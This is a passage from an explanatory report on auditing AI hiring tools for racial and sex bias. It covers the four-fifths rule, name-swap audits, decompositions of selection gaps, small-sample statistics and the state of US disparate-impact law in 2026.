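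The city's selection example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. An auditor has to state how many such people there are, but not how often the tool selected them. Wrong records are harder to spot than missing ones and tend to make groups look more alike. If a fifth of the people recorded as Black in the invented pool were really White and had advanced at the White rate of 40%, the recorded Black rate would be 32% instead of 30%, and the ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.80.

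Small numbers can make either a high or a low ratio unreliable. In another of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, but if the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a White one, the Black rate would have been the higher of the two. The agencies would not assume adverse impact from such figures without other evidence. In the invented pool, six decisions would have to change in this way before the Black rate overtook the White rate, yet two would be enough to lift the ratio above 0.8. (The section on small samples covers tests for chance differences.)

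Even a sound finding of no adverse impact does not rule out disparate treatment. Other evidence can show unlawful discrimination whatever the difference in selection rates, so the EEOC rejects the idea that its rule tolerates "up to 20% discrimination".

### When the groups differ in qualifications

A low ratio does not by itself show that a tool discriminates, because one group may have more of what the job requires. If a smaller share of the Black applicants in the invented pool hold a licence that the employer is entitled to demand, a tool that checks only for that licence could produce a ratio of 0.75 while treating every applicant alike.

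US law allows for this possibility by letting the employer show that the procedure is job-related. The Guidelines call this validation and accept three kinds of evidence. Evidence of criterion-related validity shows that scores predict or correlate with job performance. Evidence of content validity shows that the procedure represents important parts of the work, as a typing test does for a typist. Evidence of construct validity shows that the procedure measures a characteristic that matters for success in the job, such as attention to detail.

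A criterion-related study of a language model would compare its scores with the later job performance of the people hired. Such a study is slow and leaves out everyone the tool rejected. Content validity may be easier to show if the prompt tells the model to check for specific licences and experience. A score for "culture fit" would presumably be much harder to defend.

The objection therefore succeeds only if the tool measures the qualifications in which the groups differ. Real differences in experience do not justify a tool that rejects people for the phrasing of their résumés. For this reason, *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) puts job-relatedness at the centre of the law on AI screening. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, warns that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately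 explain. Such an employer would have to rely on statistical evidence that the scores predict job performance.

Even a validated procedure may have an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with less adverse impact. Under the Guidelines, employers should look for such alternatives as part of a validity study, including other ways of using the same procedure. This is a serious demand on employers that use language models, because they can try another model, a reworded prompt or a different cutoff for all applicants within an afternoon, although showing that an alternative is equally valid takes longer.

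The Guidelines also warn that evidence good enough to justify a pass mark may not justify ranking. An employer might show that applicants with low scores are unqualified but have no evidence that the top tenth will do better than the next tenth. The choice between a pass mark and ranking can greatly change the impact ratio, as the table of cutoffs shows.

### Whether the four-fifths rule is the legal test

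Computer scientists often present the four-fifths rule as the law itself. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for example, calls it the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that this confuses several meanings of "disparate impact". In law, the term refers to a body of doctrine and to a finding that someone has violated it. In computing, it has come to mean a ratio with a threshold of 0.8, which fairness software can calculate from any table of decisions.

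Watkins and colleagues argue that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a finding in court. A claimant must first choose a suitable comparison population, and that choice can be disputed. For example, if few of the firefighters who serve Brooklyn are women, the right comparison might be with the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city. The claimant then needs a statistical test that suits the facts, and evidence that the employer's practice caused the disparity. Courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule. Watkins and colleagues describe the rule as something that regulators with limited resources use outside court.

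Translating the rule into software also changed it. The Guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, but the software version usually divides by the rate of the majority or "privileged" group. In Gaebler and colleagues' data, Black and Hispanic applicants did best when only a 5 counted as a pass. Dividing by the White rate then gives ratios above 1, so no disparity is flagged, whereas under the Guidelines an auditor would have to compare the White rate with the highest rate. The result also depends on whether the ratio uses passes or rejections. In the arrest-record example, the ratio of pass rates is 0.94, which looks harmless, but the ratio of rejection rates is 2.5.

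Watkins and colleagues are right about the courts, and the EEOC's own explanation of the rule supports them. Still, the rule has mattered to employers in practice because it indicated when a federal agency might demand evidence of validity. It has mattered less since 2025.

### The law in December 2026

In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and other federal agencies to give disparate-impact claims lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, which the Justice Department presented as helping to implement that order, goes considerably further. Under the opinion, disparate impact can be used only to expose practices that are likely to reflect intentional discrimination.

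On this reading, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and ordinary selection procedures are presumed to be job-related. The opinion's examples include aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements, which are much like the requirements the Supreme Court ruled against in *Griggs*. The examples do not include language models, and it is an open question whether the presumption would cover a score that nobody can explain. The claimant must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity and that there is an alternative that is equally effective, taking cost into account.

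The opinion's main objection is that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done better. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, even a race-neutral change amounts to intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On this view, an employer that replaced a screening model solely to raise its impact ratio could be committing intentional discrimination, although the Guidelines encourage employers to look for alternatives with less adverse impact.

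How much this matters depends on who brings the case. The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Private claims survive, but Crowell & Moring, in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), tells employers to expect litigants to attack disparate impact theory with the Justice Department's arguments.

The opinion acknowledged in June that the Uniform Guidelines were in effect, and they still appear to be, though probably not for long. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to them from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related. The EEOC plans to rescind them, though the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that this plan does not itself change the law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact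 Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would remove the four-fifths rule from the EEOC's regulations but would leave Title VII's own test, which has no numerical threshold.

New York City's formulas would also remain in force, because the city wrote them into its own rule. But the rule takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a report employers file with the EEOC on the make-up of their workforces, and the agency plans to abolish that too. The city may then have to define the categories itself.

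Illinois and California also regulate AI in hiring. Their rules don't prescribe this calculation, but they give employers a reason to measure outcomes. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make an employer's anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim.

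The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies software that filters job applications as high-risk. It requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for possible biases, which is different from comparing the selection rates of an employer's real applicants. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

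## Why the two audits can disagree about the same applicants

In the invented pool, White applicants advanced 10 percentage points more often than Black applicants, yet changing the names moved the selection rate by only 0.4 points. Both figures can be right because race can affect a decision through the name and through the rest of the résumé, and a name swap tests only the name.

### Splitting the gap

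The auditor has already run the 60 Black applicants' résumés under both kinds of name. Suppose 18 advance with Black-coded names, the same number as in the real results, and 19 advance with White-coded names. Assuming the applicants' own names affect the model in the same way as the coded ones, the auditor can use the count under White-coded names to divide the 10-point gap into the part due to names and the part due to other differences between the résumés.

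Write S(B, w) for the selection rate of the Black applicants' résumés when they carry White-coded names. The capital letter shows whose résumés they are and the small letter shows which names are on them. Then:

S(W, w) − S(B, b) = [S(B, w) − S(B, b)] + [S(W, w) − S(B, w)]

The term S(B, w) is added once and subtracted once, so the two sides are equal whatever its value. The first bracket is the effect of the name on the Black applicants' résumés. The second is the difference between the two groups' résumés when all of them carry White-coded names. With the numbers from the pool:

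40 − 30 = (31.7 − 30) + (40 − 31.7) = 1.7 + 8.3

The name therefore accounts for 1.7 points of the 10-point gap, and résumé content accounts for the other 8.3. If every Black applicant had a White-coded name, the impact ratio would rise only from 0.75 to 0.79, which still fails the four-fifths rule.

The name effect here is 1.7 points, but the name-swap gap was 0.4 because the audit averaged over all 460 résumés, 400 of which belong to White applicants. Of the White applicants' résumés, 160 advance with White-coded names and 159 with Black-coded names, a difference of 0.25 points. The overall gap is the weighted average of 1.7 and 0.25, so it mostly reflects how names affect White applicants' résumés. An auditor who wants to know how much Black applicants' names lower their advancement rate needs to calculate the gap on their résumés separately. In this pool, that gap comes from a single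 decision and could easily be due to chance.

The split also depends on which résumés the auditor uses to measure the name effect. Using the White applicants' résumés instead gives 0.25 points for the name and 9.75 for résumé content. Both splits are valid, and they can differ because a name matters more on résumés near the cutoff and one group may have more of those. Economists face the same ambiguity when they break down a wage gap between groups. An auditor can report both splits or their average.

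Some of the 8.3-point difference may come from qualifications, such as a licence that more of the White applicants hold. Some may come from proxies, such as membership in a Black professional society that the model marks down for no good reason. The law treats these two sources very differently, but one feature can be both a qualification and a proxy. For example, the name of a college can indicate an applicant's training and sometimes their race.

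### Both audits on 801 teaching applicants

Gaebler and colleagues ran both audits on Texas teaching applications that came from a public records request. Of the 1,373 applications, they kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. About two thirds of these applicants were women; 45% were Black, 39% White and 10% Hispanic.

The applicants had not reported their race or sex, so the impact ratios use labels that a coder assigned from the interview videos. A second coder checked 50 applicants and agreed on sex in 98% of cases and on race in 90%, according to the supplement by Gaebler and colleagues.

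The outcome audit began with GPT-3.5, where the direction of the racial differences depended on the cutoff. Women advanced more often than men when only a 5 counted as a pass, and at about the same rate at lower cutoffs. When the researchers calculated ratios for the other models, almost all eleven could have raised a concern under the four-fifths rule for at least one cutoff. Much of the variation arose because some models score more harshly than others. Claude Instant gave no minority applicant a 5, so its racial impact ratio at that cutoff was zero.

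For their name-swap audit, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They tested eight models in the 2024 preprint, and Mistral's models showed smaller racial differences than the others. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), describes moderate disparities, with the models slightly favouring women and non-White candidates. The supplement converts the score differences into selection rates, which differ by a few percentage points, with the largest gaps at the highest cutoffs.

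The name-swap results are more precise than the impact ratios, although both use the same 801 applications. The swap compares each application with itself under a different name, so differences in experience or interview skill cancel out. The outcome audit compares roughly 360 Black applicants with 310 White ones, so differences between individuals add noise.

The name-swap gaps kept the same direction when Gaebler and colleagues changed the set-up in several ways. They reworded the prompt by having a model translate it into another language and back. They also dropped the request for a summary, left out the interviews, and told the model to follow the EEOC's guidelines. In another variant, they replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, to check whether the model was favouring minority teachers because the district was diverse. They ran these checks only on GPT-3.5,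 so the results provide little evidence of how stable the other ten models were.

Mixtral 8x7B gave no usable rating for about a quarter of the applications, and this happened 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian-coded applicants than for White-coded ones. A comparison of scores misses this difference, but it would become a name-swap gap in decisions if an employer's software treated a missing score as a rejection.

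Taken at face value, the results at a cutoff of 4 suggest that the names helped Black and Hispanic applicants while the rest of their applications hurt them more. The name effect would be negative, and the difference in content would be larger than the whole gap. But the impact ratios are too imprecise to establish this, and at a cutoff of 5 the results of both audits leaned towards minority applicants.

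The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest are GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the gaps came from post-training, the later stage of training in which developers try, among other things, to correct a model's biases. If so, the gaps could change with every new model. Their result for GPT-3.5 also conflicts with the one in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. A later section discusses this conflict.

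### What remains when the names are gone

An employer worried about discrimination might remove names before the model reads the résumés, which is called blinding. If the model treats nameless résumés like those with White-coded names, blinding removes the name effect but not the difference in résumé content. In the invented pool, the model would then advance one more Black applicant.

Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex from the teaching applications. This changed individual ratings but had relatively little effect on the impact ratios, which is consistent with name effects of only a few percentage points.

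They also tested how much information about race and sex remained in the redacted applications. They converted each résumé and interview transcript into embeddings, trained a simple statistical model on half the applicants to predict race and sex, and measured its accuracy on the other half. The predictions were very accurate, and redaction made little difference. For example, a former job held mostly by women can reveal an applicant's sex, and an applicant's dialect can reveal race.

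This experiment shows that the information was available to a screening model, but not that any of the eleven models used it. A model could have produced the same impact ratios by scoring only teaching experience, if experience differed between the groups. Blinding removes one explanation for a low ratio, but the employer still has to choose between the others.

Removing a name can also change a score in ways unrelated to race. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI chat services on three fictitious résumés, submitting each under 18 different names and once with the name redacted. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the résumé of an underqualified applicant for a fraud-prevention job 8 to 24 points lower out of 100 with a name from any of the six race and sex groups than with no name. Comparing the groups with each other would miss most of this penalty. An employer who removed names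 from only some applications would give those applicants a large advantage.

### Three tools that the audits misjudge

Three variations on the invented pool show how a tool can pass one audit or both and still have a serious fault. In every row of the table, the tool advances 160 of the 400 White applicants. A negative name-swap gap means that the tool favours Black-coded names.

| Tool | Black applicants advanced, out of 60 | Same résumés with White-coded names | Impact ratio | Name-swap gap (points) |
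|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 18 | 19 | 0.75 | +0.4 |
| Rejects members of a Black professional society | 18 | 18 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Favours Black-coded names | 20 | 18 | 0.83 | −3.0 |
| Draws lots (average result) | 24 | 24 | 1.00 | 0 |

**Rejecting members of a Black professional society.** This tool deletes the name before it scores a résumé, so a name swap changes nothing. It would advance 40% of each group based on qualifications alone, but it rejects anyone who lists a certain Black professional society. Fifteen Black applicants list it, and six of them would otherwise have advanced, so the number of Black applicants who advance falls from 24 to 18.

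Gaebler and colleagues use a similar tool to explain why a name-swap audit is typically a conservative measure of disparate impact. An audit of that tool would correctly find that the name had no effect, but the applicant's race could still affect the score through other parts of the application. Webster recalls a real case, Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which learned from ten years of the company's own résumés to penalise the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to downgrade graduates of two women's colleges. Swapping only the first name on such a résumé would have left the penalty in place.

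An auditor can extend the swap to clubs and colleges, but auditors usually remove such features when they prepare the résumés. For example, Gaebler and colleagues gave every synthetic applicant one of three diverse universities, so their swap could not detect a penalty for attending a historically Black college.

If the 15 applicants had instead been rejected because they lacked a licence that the job required and everyone else held, every number in that row of the table would be the same. An auditor therefore could not tell, from the results of both audits alone, whether a tool discriminates through a proxy or applies a lawful requirement.

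Suppose the model favours Black-coded names. Twenty Black applicants advance, and the impact ratio of 0.83 passes the four-fifths rule. Only 18 of them would advance with White-coded names. Putting Black-coded names on the White applicants' résumés raises the number who advance from 160 to 172, so across both groups Black-coded names have a net advantage of 14 decisions. If 24 discordant pairs favour Black-coded names and 10 favour White-coded ones, McNemar's statistic is 4.97, above the threshold of 3.84.

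The 3-point gap is about as large as the one *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* measured in Llama-3.1-8B, so a bonus of this size is realistic. The bonus offsets part of a difference in résumé content, and an employer who sees only the ratio doesn't learn that names affect the decisions. If the employer then blinds the résumés and the model treats nameless applicants like White ones, the different treatment by race ends, but the ratio drops to 0.75, which is new evidence of adverse impact. Keeping the bonus to protect the ratio would be hard to defend, since Title VII also protects White applicants from disparate treatment.

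A tool that advances 40% of applicants at random treats the groups equally on average but is useless for hiring. If it chooses separately for each version of a résumé, about 48% of the pairs in a name-swap audit will be discordant, with roughly half favoring each group. A tool that gives every résumé the same score would also pass, with no discordant pairs.

Webster calls this kind of result an "Illusion of Neutrality" and found something close to it in the fast version of Grok, which ran Grok 3. On two of the three résumés, Grok gave all six race and sex groups the same average score as the nameless version. On the third, it scored the named versions 0.6 to 4.8 points lower.

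Webster then submitted each nameless résumé for the other two jobs. For a human-resources post, Grok gave the human-resources manager and the fraud applicant 92 each and a finance manager 89. The fast version of ChatGPT gave them 83, 61 and 24, respectively. The next test used two service-industry résumés with no relevant experience for a finance director post. Grok gave the well-written one 15 and the one stuffed with finance terms, which mentioned overhearing conversations about working capital, 92.

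Grok was evidently responding to something, since 15 and 92 are far apart. It seems to have given higher scores for vocabulary instead of experience. Webster also describes its scores as unstable, because a standard reliability statistic was only 0.083, where 1 is perfect agreement. But that statistic can be low because a tool gives nearly every résumé the same score, and Grok's repeated scores for identical résumés hardly varied. Its small name gaps are therefore better explained by scores that depend little on the résumé than by unstable scores.

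Webster used no real applicants and did not calculate an impact ratio. A tool that rewards keywords would pass an outcome audit only if the groups used those keywords about equally. The study is also small, with three main résumés and one prompt, and it tested versions from mid-2025. Still, the proposed remedy takes little effort. Before interpreting either audit, an employer can submit a few résumés from the wrong profession and a few stuffed with keywords, and check that they score badly. If they don't, a small name-swap gap is not evidence that the tool judges fairly. Webster notes that passing this check shows only minimal competence.

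### Separating qualifications from proxies

To tell the society from the licence, an auditor has to divide the résumé part of the gap further. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, propose doing this with causal analysis, which estimates how much of a group difference travels along each of several paths. For sex, their division is:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

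The total effect is the average difference in score between a world in which every applicant is a man and one in which every applicant is a woman, with each person's education, experience and name changing as they typically would. The effect through qualifications comes from changing only education and years of experience, and the effect through proxies from changing only the name and home state. The result depends on which set is changed first, so Yu and colleagues average the results from both orders, much as an auditor can average the two versions of the split above.

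This analysis needs résumés in which race and sex correlate with other features as they do in the population. Random name swaps break these correlations by design. Yu and colleagues therefore used US population statistics to generate 60,884 synthetic résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. Models scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for its job. Some models read the résumés as text, and others read them as images, with or without a photo of the applicant. Five jobs, three formats, two protected traits and four models per format gave 120 cases.

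In six cases, a direct effect and an indirect one largely cancelled, leaving a total close to zero, much like the tool that favours Black-coded names. In six others, only qualifications had a detectable effect, in another six only proxies did, and in 53 both did. At least in this dataset, a single overall difference usually seems to combine several effects without showing them separately.

Yu and colleagues also detected a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases in which the résumé had no photo and did not state the applicant's race or sex, but this finding needs more caution. They conclude that the models inferred these traits from features such as names and education. By their own definitions, however, influence through the name belongs to the proxy path, and influence through education belongs to qualifications. It is hard to see what else on a text résumé could carry a direct effect of sex.

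Simplified data may be part of the answer. The estimates group first names into broad categories such as male-typical, female-typical and neutral, states into four regions, and education into three levels. A model that reacted to differences within these categories would appear to have a direct effect, so the 49 cases do not amount to 49 findings of disparate treatment.

The results for accountants scored by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite illustrate another difficulty. Men had a total advantage of 1.1 points, which the estimates divide into a direct advantage of 5.3 points, an advantage of 2.0 through qualifications and a disadvantage of 6.2 through proxies. To separate sex from names, the method has to compare men and women with the same kind of name, and few men have female-typical names. When such comparisons are rare, the method can easily overestimate the effect through one path and offset the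 error in another. The large opposing effects may be real, but we would also expect them if the data could not separate the paths well.

The method rests on several other assumptions:

- No unmeasured factor influences both the features on the résumé and the score, or both group membership and the score.
- The population sources fit together. One survey supplies education and state, another supplies work experience, and separate records supply names.
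- First names depend only on sex and age, and surnames only on race. A Black woman and a White woman of the same age are thus equally likely to be called Lakisha, so the dataset leaves out the signal on which most name-swap audits rely.
- Education and experience are legitimate grounds for a decision, while names and home states are not.

Yu and colleagues say that the last of these is a legal and social judgment, and that other divisions are possible. A home state might matter for a job that requires a local licence. They have not planted a known bias in a model to see whether their estimates recover it, as Vohra and Ravikiran did for their audit. That test would be the best way to check whether the direct effects are real.

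### Auditing one decision at a time

An employer may be more interested in which applicants to reconsider than in the average size of each path. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* describes a method for finding them. The auditor divides the features into merit and proxies, resets an applicant's proxies to the values of the most favoured group, and scores the application again:

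shift = original score − score after the reset

A negative shift means the proxies lowered the applicant's score. The method flags a decision only if the reset moves the score across the cutoff, so a large shift for someone far below the cutoff raises no flag. The method needs two scores per applicant and no access to the tool's internals.

The method was tested mainly on census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for being advanced. The test used no résumés and no language model. A simple statistical model trained on those records had an impact ratio of 0.078 for women. Reversing every flagged decision raised the ratio to 0.449, still far below 0.8. The paper attributes the remaining gap to differences between men and women in features it had classified as merit, such as education and weekly hours. Differences like these also limit the effect of blinding.

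The paper's figures also show that reversing the flagged decisions would hurt many people. The model advanced 12.8% of applicants, and the reversals changed 8.0% of all decisions. Only 0.9% changed from rejected to advanced. The other 7.1% changed from advanced to rejected, which is more than half of everyone the model had advanced. The paper recommends sending flagged decisions to a human reviewer rather than reversing them automatically.

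The paper's high reported accuracy for detecting biased decisions is also less impressive than it sounds, because the paper defines a biased decision as one that changes after the reset, then tests how well the size of the shift identifies those same decisions. This shows that the ranking is useful for deciding which cases to review first, but it can't show that the list of proxies was right.

With a language model, an auditor resets a proxy by editing the résumé text. In the professional society example, the auditor would delete the society from the 15 résumés that list it and score them again. Six more Black applicants would advance, and the auditor would have found the cause that both standard audits missed. This method works only if someone thought to list the society as a proxy.

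If those 15 applicants had instead lacked a required licence, adding it to their résumés would also change six decisions. The re-scoring would look the same, so someone who knows the job has to decide beforehand that the licence is a qualification and the society is not.

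## Small samples

The impact ratio of 0.75 is exact for the 460 people in the invented pool. But an employer deciding whether to keep the tool wants to know how it will treat later applicants, and 60 Black applicants are a small sample for judging that.

### How uncertain a ratio of 0.75 is

The standard interval for an impact ratio uses its logarithm, because a ratio can't fall below zero but can rise without limit. If the two groups have selection rates p₁ and p₂ and numbers of applicants n₁ and n₂, the standard error of the logarithm is approximately:

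SE = √[(1 − p₁) / (n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂) / (n₂p₂)]

The Black applicants contribute 0.70 / 18 = 0.0389 to the sum and the White applicants 0.60 / 160 = 0.0038, which makes the standard error 0.206. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the logarithm of 0.75 and converting back gives a 95% interval from about 0.50 to 1.12. The data are therefore compatible both with a tool that advances Black applicants at half the White rate and with one that slightly favours them.

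Nine tenths of the variance comes from the 60 Black applicants. Even with an unlimited number of White applicants, the interval would run from 0.51 to 1.10, so an audit with many applicants overall can still be very imprecise about its smallest group.

A significance test leads to the same conclusion. The two-proportion test divides the difference in rates by the standard error it would have if both groups shared the overall rate of 38.7%:

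z = (0.40 − 0.30) / √[0.387 × 0.613 × (1/400 + 1/60)] = 1.48

The conventional threshold is 1.96. If the two groups had the same long-run selection rate, about 14% of pools this size would show a gap at least this large in either direction.

The name-swap audit of the same pool is much more precise. With *b*, *c* and *n* as in McNemar's test, the standard error of the gap is √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n. The confidence interval is −1.5 to +2.3 points for the name-swap gap of 0.4 points, and −2.6 to +22.6 points for the 10-point difference between the real groups. These intervals overlap, so the apparent conflict between the two audits could be mostly due to chance.

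### False alarms and missed disparities

The four-fifths rule uses the same threshold for every sample size. Suppose a tool advances 30% of each of two equally large groups in the long run. The table uses the normal approximation to estimate how often one group's rate would still fall below four-fifths of the other's.

| Applicants in each group | Chance of a ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 47% |
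| 100 | 31% |
| 200 | 15% |
| 500 | 2% |

With 50 applicants in each group, a tool that selects both groups equally would fail the rule nearly half the time.

The rule also misses real disparities. If a tool's long-run rates were 40% for White and 30% for Black applicants, more than a third of pools with 400 White and 60 Black applicants would have a ratio above 0.8. In very large samples, significance tests can flag small differences. With 10,000 applicants per group, rates of 40% and 38% give a z of 2.9, although the ratio is 0.95 and few people would call the difference serious.

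### How many applicants or pairs an audit needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. Auditors usually aim for 80%. For an outcome audit, the number of applicants required in each group is:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. For a name-swap audit, let *d* be the share of pairs that are discordant and *g* the gap, both as proportions. The number of pairs required is:

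n = [1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − g²)]² / g²

The table assumes that 12% of pairs are discordant, about the share that *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found for GPT-oss-120b. The share for the other models in the paper ranged from 2% to 15%.

| Rates to tell apart | Applicants per group, outcome audit | Pairs, name-swap audit |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 32% | 565 | 145 |
| 40% and 36% | 2,310 | 585 |
| 40% and 38% | 9,340 | 2,350 |

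The name-swap audit needs fewer cases because it compares each résumé with itself. An auditor can also create 145 pairs in an afternoon, while the invented employer would need more than nine rounds of hiring to collect 565 Black applicants.

However, the first row makes the name-swap audit look better than it should, because it assumes a large gap. A gap of 8 points with 12% of pairs discordant means that 10% of pairs favour one group and only 2% favour the other. The largest race gap in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* was about 3 points, so an auditor looking for name effects of a realistic size should plan for thousands of pairs.

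### Exact tests

The two-proportion test relies on a normal approximation that becomes unreliable when only a few people in a group advance. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. It fixes the group sizes and the total number of people advanced, then adds up the probabilities of all splits of that total between the groups that are no more likely than the observed split.

Suppose a tool advances 12 of 25 men and 5 of 25 women, an impact ratio of 0.42. The two-proportion test gives a p-value of 0.037, below the usual 0.05 threshold, but Fisher's test gives 0.072. In a sample this small, the advancing candidates can be divided between men and women in only a few ways, so the p-value moves in large jumps. As a result, when there is no real difference, Fisher's test usually reports one well under 5% of the time, but it also misses more real differences. The mid-P correction counts only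 half the probability of the observed division in each tail, which lowers the p-value here to 0.044.

Biddle and Morris (2011), in *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test*, note that adverse impact analysts have widely adopted Fisher's test for small samples, while statisticians have grown uneasy about using it by default. Watkins and colleagues point out that Fisher's test and the chi-square test, which is equivalent to the two-proportion test here, are both considered reliable but occasionally disagree. When that happens in court, a judge has to decide on the facts of the case. An auditor should therefore choose the test before seeing the results.

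A better significance test can't make up for a shortage of applicants. Collins and Morris (2008) compared several tests in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small* and found that significance testing had limited value because of its low power. In a pool with 400 White and 60 Black applicants, the two-proportion test would detect a difference between long-run selection rates of 40% and 32% only about one time in five. A non-significant result from such a pool is therefore very weak evidence that the tool is fair. The confidence interval is more informative because it shows how large a disparity the data do not rule out.

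### Pooling several rounds of hiring

Under the EEOC's text of the Uniform Guidelines, when the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider evidence from a longer period or from similar uses of the same procedure elsewhere. If a second round of hiring exactly repeated the invented pool's results, the interval for the combined impact ratio would narrow to between 0.56 and just under 1.00, and z would rise to 2.10, making the difference between the groups' rates statistically significant. Showing that the ratio is below 0.8 would require far more data, because the interval around 0.75 would exclude 0.8 only after about 40 such rounds, with 2,400 Black applicants in total.

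Few employers would run the same tool unchanged for that long. The vendor may replace the model, or the employer may reword the prompt or move the cutoff, and the pooled ratio then combines results from the current tool with results from versions no longer in use.

Pooling can also create a disparity that no single round had. In this example, the employer advances half of all applicants in spring and a fifth in autumn, with no difference between the groups either time:

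| Round | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 150 of 300 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Autumn | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 150 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 170 of 400 (42.5%) | 55 of 200 (27.5%) | 0.65 |

The pooled ratio is low because most of the Black applicants applied in autumn, when places were scarce. An auditor can avoid this by comparing the groups within each round and then combining the comparisons, as the Mantel–Haenszel test does. That test would correctly show no difference here.

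### Many decisions from few résumés

An auditor can put hundreds of names on the same résumé, but the resulting decisions are not independent. If the model reacts unusually to the résumé, that reaction affects every version.

Suppose a model scores résumés out of 100 and the effect of changing the name varies between résumés with a standard deviation τ. Each single comparison also has random noise with a standard deviation σ. With *n* résumés and *m* comparisons on each, the average gap has the standard error:

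SE = √[τ²/n + σ²/(nm)]

Testing more names per résumé shrinks only the second term. If τ is 3 points and σ is 6, then 480 different résumés with one comparison each give a standard error of 0.31 points. Twelve résumés with 40 comparisons each use the same number of requests but give a standard error of 0.91 points. An auditor who treated the 480 comparisons from those 12 résumés as independent would report an interval only a third as wide as it should be.

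Statisticians often summarise the loss as a design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of observations per cluster and the ICC is the correlation between results from the same cluster. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect language models' judgments, had 8,387 scores from 63 test items. The ICC was only 0.066, but with about 133 scores per item, the full set was equivalent to roughly 870 independent scores. Field experiments with human employers have the same problem when several résumés go to one vacancy. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) adjusted its planned sample for this and warned that ignoring it would overstate the experiment's power.

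Clustering matters less if the name effect varies little between clusters. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested four pairs on each job posting and calculated its intervals by resampling whole postings. For GPT-3.5, the interval was 1.82 to 2.43 points, the same as the formula for independent pairs gives. Subtracting one version's result from the other's had already removed differences in how strict or lenient the postings were. But that audit used about 6,000 postings and new profiles throughout, so it is weak evidence about audits that reuse a few résumés.

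Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test used twelve profiles, each under 40 names. Their five models made 600 yes-or-no decisions about White-coded applications and 600 about Black-coded ones, and the audit had 80% power to detect a callback gap of 0.47 points. With 600 independent applicants per group, the standard error alone would be about 2.9 points. The audit was presumably more precise because the models gave nearly the same answer to a profile whatever name it carried. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that any wider conclusion rests on few profiles. The main results barely changed when they left out each profile in turn, so no single profile was responsible for them, but results could still differ for profiles outside the twelve.

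An audit needs enough names as well as enough résumés. AgentFairBench used only five names per group, whereas Keita and colleagues used 670 to 1,452 full names for each combination of race and sex, and put each name on at most 12 résumés.

Repeating the same request reduces random noise but adds no new résumés or names. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on brand recommendations by language models, makes the general point that repeated queries to one model provide less information than the same number of independent observations. It endorses a recommendation from the US standards institute NIST to use statistical models that account for dependence between responses, and to estimate power by simulation.

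Some repetition is still useful, because random changes between runs add discordant pairs. If they raised the discordant share from 12% to 30%, the number of pairs needed to detect an 8-point gap would rise from 145 to about 365. Morla and colleagues simulated this trade-off for AgentFairBench's scores. With 24 profiles and two runs of each, their test had 98% power to detect a shift in one group's scores of 0.8 standard deviations of run-to-run noise, but only 66% power to detect a shift of 0.5. They recommend 36 profiles with three runs each, which raises the power for the smaller shift to 97%. They assumed that a name has the same effect on every profile, so the real power could be lower.

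### One low ratio in AgentFairBench

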